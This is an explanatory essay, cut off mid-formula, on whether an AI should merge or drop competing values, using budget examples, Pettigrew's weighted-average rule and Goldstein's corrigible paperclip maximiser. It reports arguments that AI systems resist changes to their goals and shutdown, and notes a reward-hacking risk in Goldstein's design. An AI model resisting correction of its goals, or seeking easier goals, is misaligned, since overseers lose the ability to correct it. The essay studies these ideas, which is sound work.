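# Whether weighing present and future selves favours merging an AI system's competing values into one goal

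## The choice between keeping several values and adopting one goal

An AI system that cares about several things may be able to rewrite its own code, or build a replacement to take over its work, so that the system acting afterwards pursues one coherent goal. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes, has no settled answer on whether the system should do this. Its usual methods start from a fixed set of wants and work out the best action. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, a paper on AI with general intelligence, observe that most economic theory likewise treats an agent's wants as given from outside and unchangeable. When the choice concerns the wants themselves, it can be judged by the wants the system has before the change or by those it would have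 afterwards.

Philosophers who write about such choices often divide an agent into selves. A *self* is the agent at one time, with the values it has then. The *successor* is the later self, or later system, that exists after the choice. An agent has *plural values* when it values several things for their own sake and cannot fully satisfy them all. A system that wants money only to buy medicines has just one value. *Consolidation* is any change that leaves the agent with one coherent goal, whether it merges its values, drops all but one or replaces them all with a new one.

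### Utility functions

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number representing how strongly a self values it. Since an agent rarely knows what its actions will bring about, decision theorists have it compare options by *expected utility*, which is the sum of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An option with a 60 per cent chance of an outcome worth 1, and otherwise worth nothing, has an expected utility of 0.6. An agent that maximises expected utility would reject it in favour of a guaranteed utility of 0.7.

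One utility function can cover several values. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) described a chess-playing robot whose builders also want it to play checkers. Before each action, the robot has to decide how much a game of one counts against a game of the other, and a utility function records the answer. Omohundro also argued that such a function prevents waste. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending money and ending up no better off by their own standards. An agent whose choices fit a utility function avoids this. In an earlier paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) concluded that self-improving systems would tend to clarify their goals and write them down as utility functions. This pressure towards consistency doesn't require a system to have fewer values. The robot can care about both games without going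 in circles, as long as it trades one for the other at a definite rate.

### A budget for libraries and clinics

A small invented example illustrates the choice. The arithmetic on it, here and below, does not come from any of the writers discussed.

An AI divides a budget between libraries and clinics. Each value is satisfied to the square root of its share, so if libraries receive a share *s*, the libraries value reaches √*s* and the clinics value reaches √(1 − *s*). The square root builds in diminishing returns: the first quarter of the budget takes a value to 0.5, and the other three quarters add only another 0.5. The AI cares equally about both, which gives it the utility function

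U(*s*) = ½√*s* + ½√(1 − *s*).

An even split takes each value to √0.5, or 0.707, and gives the AI its highest possible overall score, also 0.707. Spending 80 per cent on libraries and 20 per cent on clinics scores 0.671, and spending everything on one of them scores 0.5. A later essay, *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), describes the general pattern as a "resource balance principle", under which an agent should shift resources among their uses until a little more would do equal good in each. At the 80/20 split, moving a small sum from libraries to clinics adds twice as much to the score as it takes away, so the AI keeps moving money until the shares are equal.

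Now suppose the AI can drop its concern for clinics. Its successor would care only about libraries, with the utility function V(*s*) = √*s*, and would spend the whole budget on them.

| How the budget is spent | Score by the present AI's values | Score by the libraries-only successor's values |
|---|---|---|
| Half on each | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| Everything on libraries | 0.5 | 1 |

The successor gets everything it wants, which the present AI never can because its two values compete for the same money. But the two columns come from different utility functions, and nothing so far justifies comparing the entries in a row as if they used the same unit.

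### The argument for keeping one's goals

The standard answer is that the AI should refuse to change its values. Omohundro argues that an agent able to plan will foresee that its later actions depend on its later utility function. When it considers changing that function, it therefore predicts what its later self would do and judges the results by its present utility function. Omohundro's chess robot would resist being made to care about checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. Miller and colleagues make the same point about a system that makes paperclips and is considering switching to thumbtacks. When it decides, it still wants paperclips, so it judges the new goal by how many paperclips would result and will probably keep its old goal.

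In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) calls this tendency "goal-content integrity" and limits it to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent will still revise its subgoals whenever it learns something useful. He also thinks that for software the tendency is more fundamental than self-preservation, because a program that can copy itself or move between machines has little reason to preserve any particular copy. The AI with the budget is an example. It has no reason to resist being switched off and replaced by a system that would also split the money evenly, since that outcome also scores 0.707, but it does have reason to resist a successor with different values.

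In the example, if the AI drops clinics, the libraries value rises by 0.293 and the clinics value falls by 0.707. Each counts for half, so the present AI loses 0.207 overall. An agent with several values has to judge a change by its effect on all of them together, so the gain to libraries alone does not give the AI a reason to go ahead. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) warns against a similar mistake about self-preservation, which is to infer that survival helps with an agent's whole set of final goals because it helps with one of them.

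The libraries-only successor's perfect score of 1 gives the present AI no reason to create it, because the present AI wants funded libraries and funded clinics and has no separate wish for a later system to score highly. Miller and colleagues reason similarly about "wireheading", in which an AI gives itself a goal that is very easy to satisfy, or tampers with the internal gauge that measures its progress. They accept that wireheading is a real worry but deny that an agent judging by its old goal would do it. If an AI did tamper with the gauge, they would conclude that its builders had misread its goal and that it had wanted a high reading all along.

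It is less certain how far the argument applies to real systems. Omohundro presented his "drives" as tendencies that appear unless something counteracts them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to examine what agents with randomly selected desires would choose, and found a bias towards preserving desires. This gives some support for a tendency of the kind Omohundro described, but a bias falls well short of a guarantee, and in some cases an agent's own values favour changing its desires.

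### When present values favour a change

Miller and colleagues say that a rational AI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to better satisfy its current one. This test allows exceptions, and the example shows how large the incentive to change must be.

Threats are the simplest case. Omohundro thinks that a system facing destruction would accept a change that saved some of its original goals. Suppose the AI's operators may close it down, leaving the budget unspent, unless it agrees to value only libraries. If the chance of closure is *p*, refusing has an expected utility of 0.707 × (1 − *p*), while agreeing guarantees 0.5. When *p* is above about 29 per cent, giving up clinics serves the AI's present values better than refusing.

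Payment can also lead a system to change its values. Omohundro imagines a very poor system that agrees to promote a marketer's products in return for money. If a donor offered to double the AI's budget on condition that it drop clinics, the AI would be exactly indifferent, because spending twice the money on libraries alone scores ½√2, or 0.707, the same as it scores now. A larger offer would make dropping clinics the better choice. Both Omohundro and Bostrom say that an agent might also delete part of its utility function if storing it took too many resources. In the example, keeping both values would have to use more than half the budget to justify deleting one, and Omohundro himself thought the case unlikely to matter.

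The most discussed exception, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, involves dealings with other agents. An agent may gain by changing itself so that it will carry out its threats or keep its promises. Miller and colleagues give the example of an AI that promises Alice a reward for treating it well. After she has treated it well, the AI has no reason to give her the reward; Alice foresees this and treats it badly. If the AI could visibly alter its utility function so that breaking its word greatly lowered its utility, Alice would trust it and both would gain. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, also mention an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts. The method works only if others can at least partly see the change and the AI depends on how they treat it. Miller and colleagues expect an AI far stronger than everyone else to leave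 its utility function alone, and one struggling to survive among equals to give up nearly all of its original goal.

Bostrom also notes that an agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the sort of agent that compassion motivates. An AI that valued single-mindedness for its own sake would count consolidation as a benefit, and it would drop clinics without any threat or payment if that benefit were worth more than 0.207 to it. But it would have to value single-mindedness already. In all these cases the present self remains the only judge. The cases other than this last one have little to do with unity, since a large enough bribe could equally persuade the AI to take on a third value.

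### Whether abandoning a goal is irrational

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, challenge the basis of the standard answer. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. An agent can have the first without any of the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* considers a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows that pressing a certain button will do it. In deciding to press the button, he achieves a kind of coherence between means and end, however terrible the end. Omohundro and Bostrom rely on means-rationality alone because they want their argument to apply to an agent whatever its goals are. Southan and colleagues claim that means-rationality does not forbid an agent from abandoning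 a goal.

Their reasoning depends on when the supposed failure takes place. Suppose the AI drops its goal of funding clinics on Monday night and the budget arrives on Tuesday. On Tuesday it gives clinics nothing, but by then it no longer has the goal, and nobody is irrational for neglecting the means to a goal they do not have. On Monday it did have the goal, but no clinic had yet gone without money. So the AI never holds the goal and fails at it at the same time. This claim is compatible with the fact that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and it is not a prediction that AI systems will change their goals.

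The argument has a precedent in the philosophy of practical reason. On the wide-scope view of means-end rationality, it is irrational only to combine having an end, believing that some means is necessary to it, and not intending that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists dropping the end as one of the ways to avoid this combination, along with intending the means and giving up the belief. It also records the objection that these options do not seem equally rational, since giving up a belief merely because it is inconvenient looks worse than the other two.

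The main reply to Southan and colleagues is that the AI fails on Monday night. It still wants clinics to have money on Tuesday, and it knows that they will get it only if its Tuesday self still cares about them. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to something the AI wants on Monday night, and it declines to take that means. Few people would excuse the AI for throwing away the only password to the clinics' bank account that night just because the harm came a day later. Southan and colleagues agree about ordinary means such as the password, but they make an exception where the means is keeping the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time the failure comes. Critics think this is irrelevant, because they consider an agent irrational if it passes up a means it knows to be necessary, whatever it wants later.

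Whether an AI loses anything by dropping a goal depends on what having the goal amounts to. An AI might want clinics to have money only for as long as it goes on wanting this, as a person wants to finish a crossword. Such an AI loses nothing when it drops the goal. Or it might want clinics to have money whatever its own later attitude, and then dropping the goal is a loss by the standard it holds on Monday. The AI in the example is of the second kind, because its utility function depends on how the budget is spent and not on what anyone will want on Tuesday. For an agent like that, the reply seems right and the loss of 0.207 is real. It remains an open question whether advanced AI systems will be like that. Southan has described the paper's target as narrow, and finds it plausible that AI systems will have self-preserving preferences for reasons unrelated to means-rationality in general.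 The dispute continues. *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, from June 2026, cites the paper among the criticisms of instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones.

Resolving this dispute would not determine what the AI should choose. If the reply succeeds, the AI refuses because 0.5 is less than 0.707, but both numbers are the present self's utilities. The goal-preservation argument leaves out the successor's utilities without defending the omission. The argument did not need such a defence for its original purpose of predicting what capable agents will do, and Bostrom explicitly sets aside whether their behaviour would be prudentially rational or morally justified. If Southan and colleagues are right, the AI may drop clinics without violating means-rationality, but it may also drop libraries or keep both, and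 means-rationality gives it no reason to prefer any of these options. Recommending one would require a way to weigh the present self's loss against any gain to the successor. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew has proposed choosing the option with the highest weighted average of utility across the selves involved.

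## How a weighted average of selves judges a change of values

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) developed his rule for people whose choices may change what they care about. One of his examples is Aneri, who has been offered two jobs, one as a police officer and one as a conservation officer for her local council. She currently values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job would suit her as she is, and she would find police work frustrating. But she knows that people tend to adopt their workplace's values. If she joined the police, she would probably come to value conformity much more, and the job would then suit her better than the conservation job would suit her now.

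Aneri is in much the same position as the AI that could drop its concern for clinics. Her present values favour staying as she is, but the self she could become would be better satisfied. Pettigrew thinks neither self should decide alone. If the present self always decided, Aneri could give up her current values only if doing so served them. If the future self always decided, she would have to adopt any values that her new circumstances would satisfy better.

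He also considers ways of avoiding the conflict. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), he describes the view that people's deepest preferences never change. Someone who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety may have wanted physical pleasure all along. It is hard to find such a constant preference behind the decision to become a parent, and an AI that values libraries and clinics for their own sake has no deeper preference behind those values. On another view, the chooser should ask which preferences they would prefer to have. He objects that this higher-order preference often changes along with the rest, so the chooser still has to decide which self to listen to. The book discusses a third view, on which there is one true utility function and every self is estimating it. He finds this implausible because it would require an objective fact about exactly how much better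 self-direction is than conformity, or libraries than clinics.

### The Aggregate Utility Solution

Pettigrew's own answer is to treat the choice as a group decision. In a later blog post, he describes a person making a choice as "a corporate entity, a collective" made up of different selves. The self making the decision does so on behalf of them all. He calls his four-step rule the Aggregate Utility Solution.

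1. List the possible states of the world, including in each one the utility function that the agent has at each time. "Aneri joins the police and comes to prize conformity" and "Aneri joins the police and her values stay the same" are therefore different states.
2. For each option, assign every state a probability, using the agent's current credences, or degrees of confidence.
3. For each state, give the selves that exist in it weights that sum to one, and take the weighted average of their utilities. This is the decision-making utility of the state.
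4. Multiply each state's decision-making utility by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total.

In symbols, the decision-making utility of a state *x* is

D(*x*) = α₁U₁(*x*) + α₂U₂(*x*) + …, where α₁ + α₂ + … = 1,

and the value of an option *a* is the sum, over all the states, of P(*x* given *a*) × D(*x*). If the agent's values never change, every self has the same utilities, the average equals each of them, and the rule gives the same advice as ordinary expected utility theory.

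Each self assigns a utility to the whole history of the world, including what happens after that self is gone. The present AI's utility of 0.5 for a libraries-only budget therefore counts even though its successor will spend the money. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, calls the utilities of a self at one time "local" and the weighted average "global". A self's utilities count only for outcomes in which it exists. If Aneri chooses conservation, she never becomes the police officer who would have thought poorly of it, so that opinion does not count.

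In Pettigrew's example, Aneri's present self assigns a utility of 3 to police work and 5 to conservation. If she joins the police, her later self will assign police work 10. Pettigrew leaves her past selves out of the average, so the successor weight *w* goes to her later self and 1 − *w* to her present self. Conservation would not change her values, so its decision-making utility is 5 whatever the weights. Police work has a decision-making utility of 3(1 − *w*) + 10*w* = 3 + 7*w*, which is more than 5 when *w* exceeds 2/7. At equal weights, police work has a utility of 6.5, so she should choose it over conservation.

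The calculation treats the change in Aneri's values as certain. If the change instead has probability *p*, and being a police officer with her present values is worth 3, then police work is worth 3 + 7*pw*. With equal weights, she should join only if *p* is above 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

### Why the rule averages utilities

Pettigrew rejects combining the selves' rankings of the options, as in an election, mainly because rankings leave out how strongly each self prefers one thing to another. Another objection comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings meets three conditions that look reasonable. The conditions are that the group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does, that no single member should always get their way, and that the group's ranking of two options should depend only on how its members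 rank those two. Pettigrew gives this theorem less weight because he doubts the last condition.

He compares two groups of three voters. In the first group, the voters score option A at 10, 4 and 7, and option B at 1, 5 and 3. In the second, they score A at 5, 1 and 6, and B at 4, 10 and 4. Two people in each group prefer A and one prefers B, so any method that uses only rankings must treat the groups alike. But the first group's average scores are 7 for A and 3 for B, while the second group's are 4 for A and 6 for B. The AI with the budget would have the same difficulty. It ranks an even split above spending everything on libraries, and its successor would rank them the other way round. Counting rankings gives a tie, however much or little the successor would care about the difference.

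Another possibility is to average the selves' expected utilities, which combine what each self wants with what it believes. Averaging utilities and beliefs separately sometimes overrules a preference that every self shares, but averaging expected utilities never does. Pettigrew accepts overruling shared preferences because he thinks agreement can be superficial. He imagines two rescuers, Kai and Leo, with ten miners trapped in one of two flooding shafts. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither kills one. Kai is certain that the miners are in shaft A, and Leo is certain that they are in shaft B. Both therefore think it would be better to block one of the shafts than to block neither. But someone who trusted them equally would block neither, since that saves nine miners and blocking either shaft saves five on average. Pettigrew concludes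 that a group should combine its members' reasons before it draws a verdict from them.

He then makes an exception for beliefs. The rule averages the selves' utilities but uses only the present self's credences. All the selves aim to believe what is true, and a rational agent's present credences already take account of what it knows about its other selves' beliefs. Values have no such common target. If the AI expected its successor to believe that libraries cure disease, it could disregard that belief, but it would still have to count how much the successor valued libraries.

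Averaging strengths of preference requires measuring them, which Pettigrew does using gambles. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 10 for the best, an outcome has a utility of 7.5 if the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and taking a gamble with a 75 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 25 per cent chance of the worst. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, objects that this method goes wrong when risk is part of what makes an experience worthwhile, as in mountaineering, and she thinks many life-changing choices are like this. The objection does not affect the budget example, because that AI cares only about how the money is spent, but it could affect an AI that valued taking a chance on what it would become.

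### The case for a weighted average

Numbers can also be combined using medians or geometric means. Pettigrew defends the weighted average with the principle that a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines, which he calls minimal mutilation. In the budget example, the present AI scores an even split at 0.707 and libraries alone at 0.5, while the successor scores them at 0.707 and 1. A compromise that scored the even split at 0.6 and libraries alone at 0.75 would be further from both selves than necessary, because raising the 0.6 to 0.707 would bring it closer to both.

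A theorem generalises this point. If the distance between two sets of utilities is measured like the straight-line distance between two points, every proposal except a weighted average has an alternative that is closer to every self. Pettigrew supports this measure with five conditions. One is that two selves grow no further apart when they consider a new outcome and give it the same score. Another is that if two selves rank a pair of outcomes the same way, swapping one self's scores for that pair moves it further from the other self. Only straight-line distance, or a measure that always ranks distances in the same order, meets all five.

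How much this proves depends on the conditions. Pettigrew says that researchers have proposed many attractive conditions on combining judgements and that no method satisfies all of them, so he also has to argue that the ones his method fails are less important. The theorem also assumes that the selves form a group whose views ought to be combined. An AI that regarded its successor as a stranger could accept the theorem and still ask why the successor's views should count. Finally, the theorem does not determine the weights. In the budget example, any pair of scores with 0.707 for the even split and a score between 0.5 and 1 for libraries alone is a weighted average. One such average gives the present self all the weight, in which case the AI keeps its goals, as Omohundro predicted.

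Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that this freedom leaves the rule with little practical use. In one of Pettigrew's cases, Fernando can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do it now, but knows that when he retires he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. Burri replies that the rule cannot support this verdict, because it requires only that the weights sum to one.

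Pettigrew also advises that it is reasonable to give more weight to selves that resemble one's present self. Burri responds with the example of Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will prefer charity later. Under this advice, Fernanda should commit the money to portraits, although her later values seem morally better. One could add that morally better values deserve more weight, but Burri expects the list of such considerations to be very long, and the theory offers little explanation of how they interact. She still recommends Pettigrew's book because she doubts that any work in decision theory could do much better.

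Burri seems right that the rule alone does not tell an agent what to do. Pettigrew has since written that a chooser has an obligation, which can be overridden, to give each self some weight. This rules out ignoring the successor without a reason but allows most weightings. An agent can still use the rule to work out how much weight a successor would need for a change to be worth making.

### How much weight the successor needs

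Pettigrew works out this threshold for Aneri, and the same reasoning gives a general formula. Let *n* be the utility of staying as one is, *m* the present self's utility for the change, and *k* the successor's utility for the change. Staying leaves the agent's values as they were, so all its selves agree and the decision-making utility is *n* at any weights. The decision-making utility of the change is (1 − *w*)*m* + *wk*, or *m* + *w*(*k* − *m*). As long as *k* is greater than *m*, this exceeds *n* when

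*w* > (*n* − *m*) / (*k* − *m*).

The right-hand side is the break-even weight, which equals a loss divided by the sum of that loss and a gain. The loss, *n* − *m*, is how much worse the present self rates changing than staying the same. The gain, *k* − *n*, is how much more satisfied the successor would be than the agent would have been if it had stayed the same.

For the AI considering whether to drop clinics, *n* is 0.707, *m* is 0.5 and *k* is 1. The loss is 0.207 and the gain is 0.293, so the break-even weight is 0.207/0.5, or about 0.414. Equal weights therefore favour the change, by 0.75 to 0.707. This assumes that the successor's 1 and the present AI's 0.707 are on a common scale, which needs a separate argument.

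The table compares this with Aneri's choice and with another of Pettigrew's examples, in which someone slightly prefers a child-free life but would come to value parenthood enormously after adopting a child.

| Choice | Staying (*n*) | Change, by present values (*m*) | Change, by successor's values (*k*) | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a child | 12 | 8 | 128 | 0.033 |
| Joining the police | 5 | 3 | 10 | 0.286 |
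| Dropping clinics | 0.707 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.414 |

Dropping clinics requires the most weight on the successor because satisfaction has so little room to improve. The present AI already scores 0.707, and even a perfectly satisfied successor would score only 1. The prospective parent's later self, by contrast, would score more than ten times what staying child-free offers. If the successor would be no more satisfied than the agent already is (*k* ≤ *n*), no weight can make up for a loss to the present self.

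The rule can also advise against a change that the present self wants. In a variant of the adoption case, the prospective parent assigns 128 to parenthood and 120 to staying child-free, but after adopting would assign parenthood only 12 and the child-free life 8. Both selves prefer parenthood. But if the later self has a quarter of the weight, adopting is worth 99 and staying child-free 120, so the rule advises against adopting. Similarly, an AI's present values might favour accepting a large payment to take on a nearly unattainable goal, but its successor's poor prospects would count against accepting.

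The operators' threat to close the AI down lowers the break-even weight. By present values alone, giving in was worthwhile only if the chance of closure was above about 29 per cent. Under the weighted average, a 10 per cent chance of closure reduces the value of refusing to 0.636 and the break-even weight to about 0.273.

These calculations compare options with the same number of selves or, in the case of closure, an outcome that every self would score at zero. Pettigrew concedes that making the weights sum to one is a strong and possibly implausible assumption when the number of selves differs between options. He compares it to average utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise average wellbeing however many people there are. The problem is more pressing for software than for people, because an AI that could run a thousand copies of its successor would have to decide whether the copies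 share one successor's weight or each get their own.

### Goldstein's paperclip maximiser

In a draft paper, the philosopher Simon Goldstein proposes building AI systems that use Pettigrew's rule. He wants them to be corrigible, meaning that they let humans change their goals, because designers will sometimes give a system the wrong goal.

Goldstein imagines an AI that has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. If it keeps its goal, it will make another 500. If it accepts a new goal from its designers, it will make 500 staples instead and value each at 10. By its present values, keeping the goal scores 1,000 and switching scores 500, so an ordinary maximiser would refuse. The successor would score switching at 5,000. At equal weights, switching scores 2,750 and keeping the goal still scores 1,000, so the AI accepts. The break-even weight on the successor's values, which he does not calculate,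 is only 1/9.

Goldstein attaches two conditions. The AI has to trust the researchers to deliver the utility function they promise, and the new function has to assign more utility to comparably difficult work, which he calls sweetening. In his example, the AI does not need much trust. Suppose that a failed switch would leave it with its old values and only 500 paperclips, while refusing would guarantee it 1,000. At equal weights, it should still accept if the chance of success is above 2/9, or about 22 per cent. Sweetening matters much more. If the successor valued staples at 1 each, both selves would score the switch at 500, and the AI should refuse whatever the weights. At equal weights, the successor has to value each staple at more than 3 for the AI to accept.

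This makes the AI corrigible only towards goals on which it expects to score highly. If its designers wanted to give it a goal on which the successor would score below 1,000, it would refuse at any weight. It would also have a reason to seek out, without being asked, goals that would give it higher scores, a form of reward hacking that Goldstein recognises and tries to prevent.

Goldstein's AI has one goal before the switch and one after it, so his example replaces a goal without making the system more unified. The number of goals a self has is not a factor in the rule. The rule would favour splitting a single goal into five if the successor with five goals scored highly enough. It can favour consolidation only if having one goal raises the successor's score.

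### How finely to describe the outcomes

The rule's verdict can depend on how detailed the descriptions of outcomes are. Matthias Hild showed this for methods that average a group's utilities and beliefs separately. Pettigrew describes Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* or stay at home. Both give staying at home a utility of 0. The film is either a biography of the president or a political drama set in the city. Maura gives the biography a utility of 3 and the drama −5, and she is 75 per cent confident that it is the biography. Noni has the opposite tastes and is 75 per cent confident that it is the drama. Each expects a utility of 1 from going. If seeing *Washington* counts as one outcome, its average utility is 1 and they should go. But if the biography and the drama count as separate outcomes, each has an average utility of −1 and they should stay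 at home.

The two answers differ because the utility of a loosely described outcome already depends on beliefs about that outcome. Noni's score of 1 for seeing the film depends on her confidence that it is a drama. Averaging her score with Maura's brings in both sets of beliefs, even though at least one set must be mistaken.

Using only the present self's credences does not remove the problem, because a later self's beliefs can still enter through its utilities. Pettigrew gives the example of someone deciding whether to adopt a child called Sophie. The adopter's later values would depend on whether they believe Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert. If the outcome is just "becoming Sophie's parent", adopting scores 2 and not adopting scores 1, but if the outcomes also specify Sophie's temperament, adopting scores 0. Oddly, the example's probabilities include a one-in-three chance that the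 parent ends up certain of something false about her. If the parent's later confidence were accurate on average, both descriptions would give 2, so the reversal comes from later selves whose beliefs the present self should not trust.

An overconfident successor could cause the same trouble for the AI. Suppose the libraries-only successor would score its budget at 1 if people used the libraries and 0 if they did not, and would be certain that people would use them. The present AI puts the chance at 80 per cent and gives a libraries-only budget a utility of 0.5 either way. If the outcome is "everything goes to libraries", the successor scores it at 1, the equal-weight average is 0.75, and the AI should drop clinics. If used and unused libraries are separate outcomes, their averages are 0.75 and 0.25. Weighted by the present AI's credences, these come to 0.65, which is less than the 0.707 for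 keeping both values, so the AI should keep both.

Pettigrew replies that the right level of description specifies everything that any of the agent's past, present or possible future selves cares about. Further detail changes none of their utilities, so it cannot change the verdict. If all the selves care only about pleasure and pain, for example, the description can leave out the number of stars in the universe and Mozart's height. In the budget case, the successor cares whether people use the libraries, so the outcomes must specify this, and 0.65 is the correct figure. Pettigrew also proves that the level of description does not affect how an option is evaluated if the agent is certain how its utilities would develop and expects no new evidence. The simpler version of the budget example meets these conditions, so its result of 0.75 stands.

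The reply fits his general view that one should combine the reasons behind judgements before combining the judgements themselves. But it means the AI can use the rule only if it knows every distinction its possible successors would care about, including those that don't matter to the AI now. That should be easier when the successor keeps one of the AI's existing values than when it adopts an entirely new goal.

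## What plural values are and the ways to consolidate them

The AI with the budget has so far always given libraries and clinics equal weight. Other agents with several values may have no settled view of how to weigh them, or a view that keeps changing. Which kind of agent the AI is determines what there is to consolidate and whether its present self has reason to object.

### Fixed, unsettled and varying rates

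Let *p* be the share of the AI's concern that goes to libraries. It then scores a split of the budget at

*p*√*s* + (1 − *p*)√(1 − *s*),

and *p* sets the rate at which it trades one value against the other. The AI described so far has a fixed rate of 0.5, so although its values are plural it already has a single utility function.

An AI with unsettled rates treats a range of values of *p* as equally acceptable. It prefers one plan to another only if the first scores higher at every rate in the range. If its rates run from 0.4 to 0.6, it prefers an even split to spending everything on libraries, because the even split scores 0.707 at every rate and libraries alone score at most 0.6. But it has no preference between an even split and an 80/20 split in favour of libraries, because the 80/20 split scores 0.626 at one end of the range and 0.716 at the other. Decision theorists call such preferences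 incomplete.

Having no preference is different from being indifferent. An indifferent agent would choose the 80/20 plan if someone added a single coin to it. The AI with unsettled rates still would not rank the two plans, because the two ends of its range would still favour different plans.

The rates can also vary. An AI might have a rate of 0.8 on odd days and 0.2 on even days, giving it a complete set of preferences each day that conflicts with the previous day's. Some apparent variation is harmless. An AI might favour libraries in towns that already have a hospital and clinics in towns that don't. If it approves of both policies wherever it is working, it has one utility function that takes the town into account, and its rates are fixed. The rates really vary only if the AI, while it favours libraries, would like to redirect the money it will later spend on clinics.

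### Merging, dropping and replacing

*Merging* keeps all of an agent's values and fixes the rates at which the agent trades them off. This is possible only if those rates are unsettled or varying. An agent whose rates are already fixed can become more single-minded only by giving up something it cares about, either by *dropping* all its values but one or by *replacing* them all.

| Rates between the values | Merging | Dropping | Replacing |
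|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Changes nothing | Present self objects | Present self objects |
| Unsettled | Every rate can favour it, if it ends waste | Some rates may favour it and others oppose it | Every rate opposes it |
| Varying | Every day's self can favour it | Depends on the day | Every day's self opposes it |

The entries for dropping and replacing leave out threats and payments, which can make almost any change worthwhile. They also assume that the new goal does nothing for the old values. Suppose the AI's successor would care only about parks and spend the whole budget on them. The present AI scores that outcome at 0, a loss of 0.707, while the successor scores it at 1. If the scores share a scale, the break-even weight is 0.707, against 0.414 for dropping clinics.

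A new goal need not be so bad by the present AI's values. A successor might care only about how long the town's residents live, and might find that splitting the budget evenly between libraries and clinics lengthened their lives the most. The present AI would score that budget at 0.707 and would not object to it.

### When unsettled rates waste money

Suppose the AI's rates are completely unsettled, so *p* could be anything from 0 to 1. It allocates two-fifths of the budget to each service and loses the remaining fifth because it cannot decide how to spend it before the financial year ends. Each value reaches √0.4, or 0.632, so the AI scores 0.632 at every rate. If it merged its values at a rate of 0.5, it would spend the whole budget evenly and score 0.707, again at every rate. The merged successor would also score this outcome at 0.707. The weighted average is therefore 0.707 for merging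 and 0.632 for staying the same, whatever the weights.

This agreement depends on the rate the merger sets. A successor with a rate of 0.8 would give libraries 94 per cent of the money. The clinics value would fall from 0.632 to 0.243, and at the rates that favour clinics, the merger would be worse than no merger. Both values do at least as well as before only if each service receives at least two-fifths of the budget, which requires a merged rate between about 0.45 and 0.55. With less waste to recover, this range would be narrower, and with no waste it would shrink to the rate that preserves the existing split.

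The essay *Why Not Subagents?* makes a more general claim: an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by its own standards if it completes them. In an earlier essay, one of its authors had argued that such an agent need not lose anything. The new argument uses the example of John and David, who are choosing a pizza together. Both like sausage best and cheese least. Of the other toppings, John prefers pepperoni, then mushroom, then anchovy, while David prefers anchovy, then pepperoni, then mushroom. They receive several offers to swap their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and accept only if both prefer the new pizza.

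As a pair, John and David behave like a single agent with incomplete preferences. John refuses to swap mushroom for anchovy, and David refuses to swap anchovy for pepperoni, so the pair makes neither swap, even though both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. So they make a contract before the offers begin. It sets a probability that John must give up his veto on the first swap, and another that David must give up his on the second. Raising John's probability makes them more likely to end up with anchovy, while raising David's makes them less likely to. They can therefore choose probabilities that leave the chance of anchovy unchanged and turn some of the mushroom outcomes into pepperoni.

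The essay does not give the size of the gain, but it is easy to calculate for a simple case. Suppose John and David start with cheese and receive three offers, each equally likely to be any of the five toppings. Without a contract, they finish with mushroom 10.4 per cent of the time and pepperoni 23.2 per cent. If John always gives up his veto and David gives up his with probability 7/9, mushroom falls to 5.6 per cent and pepperoni rises to 28 per cent. The chances of the other three toppings stay the same.

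*Why Not Subagents?* extends this to any agent that prefers one option to another and cannot rank a third against either. The paper concludes that such an agent has an incentive to modify itself until a utility function describes its preferences. This matters for AI safety because the philosopher Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to build systems that do not resist being shut down. That safeguard might not last if capable systems tended to complete their preferences.

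But an agent can avoid the loss without settling its rates. John and David lose out because they judge each swap separately and ignore later offers. The essay acknowledges that such short-sighted trading is odd for people farsighted enough to sign a contract. An agent that compared whole plans could rule out any plan it ranked below another available plan. It would reject judging each swap separately, since the contract's results are better by its own standards, and it could follow the better plan while still having no preference between mushroom and anchovy. To show that the agent should complete its preferences, one would have to show that it ranks doing so above every other plan, including this one.

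The AI with the budget could instead adopt a rule of spending all the money, and toss a coin whenever it cannot rank the ways to spend it. This would be a smaller change than merging its values. If the coin sent the last fifth to libraries, the libraries value would rise to 0.775 and the clinics value would stay at 0.632, so this plan would score at least as high as the wasteful one at every rate. The AI should therefore stop wasting money whatever the rate, and merging is one way to do that. If the AI already splits the whole budget evenly, merging at a rate of 0.5 gains it nothing.

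### Dropping a value when the rates are unsettled

Suppose, then, that the AI wastes nothing. Its rates are still unsettled, but it splits the budget evenly and scores 0.707 at every rate. If it dropped clinics, its successor would spend everything on libraries and score 1. The present AI would score that outcome at *p*, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting these figures into the break-even formula gives

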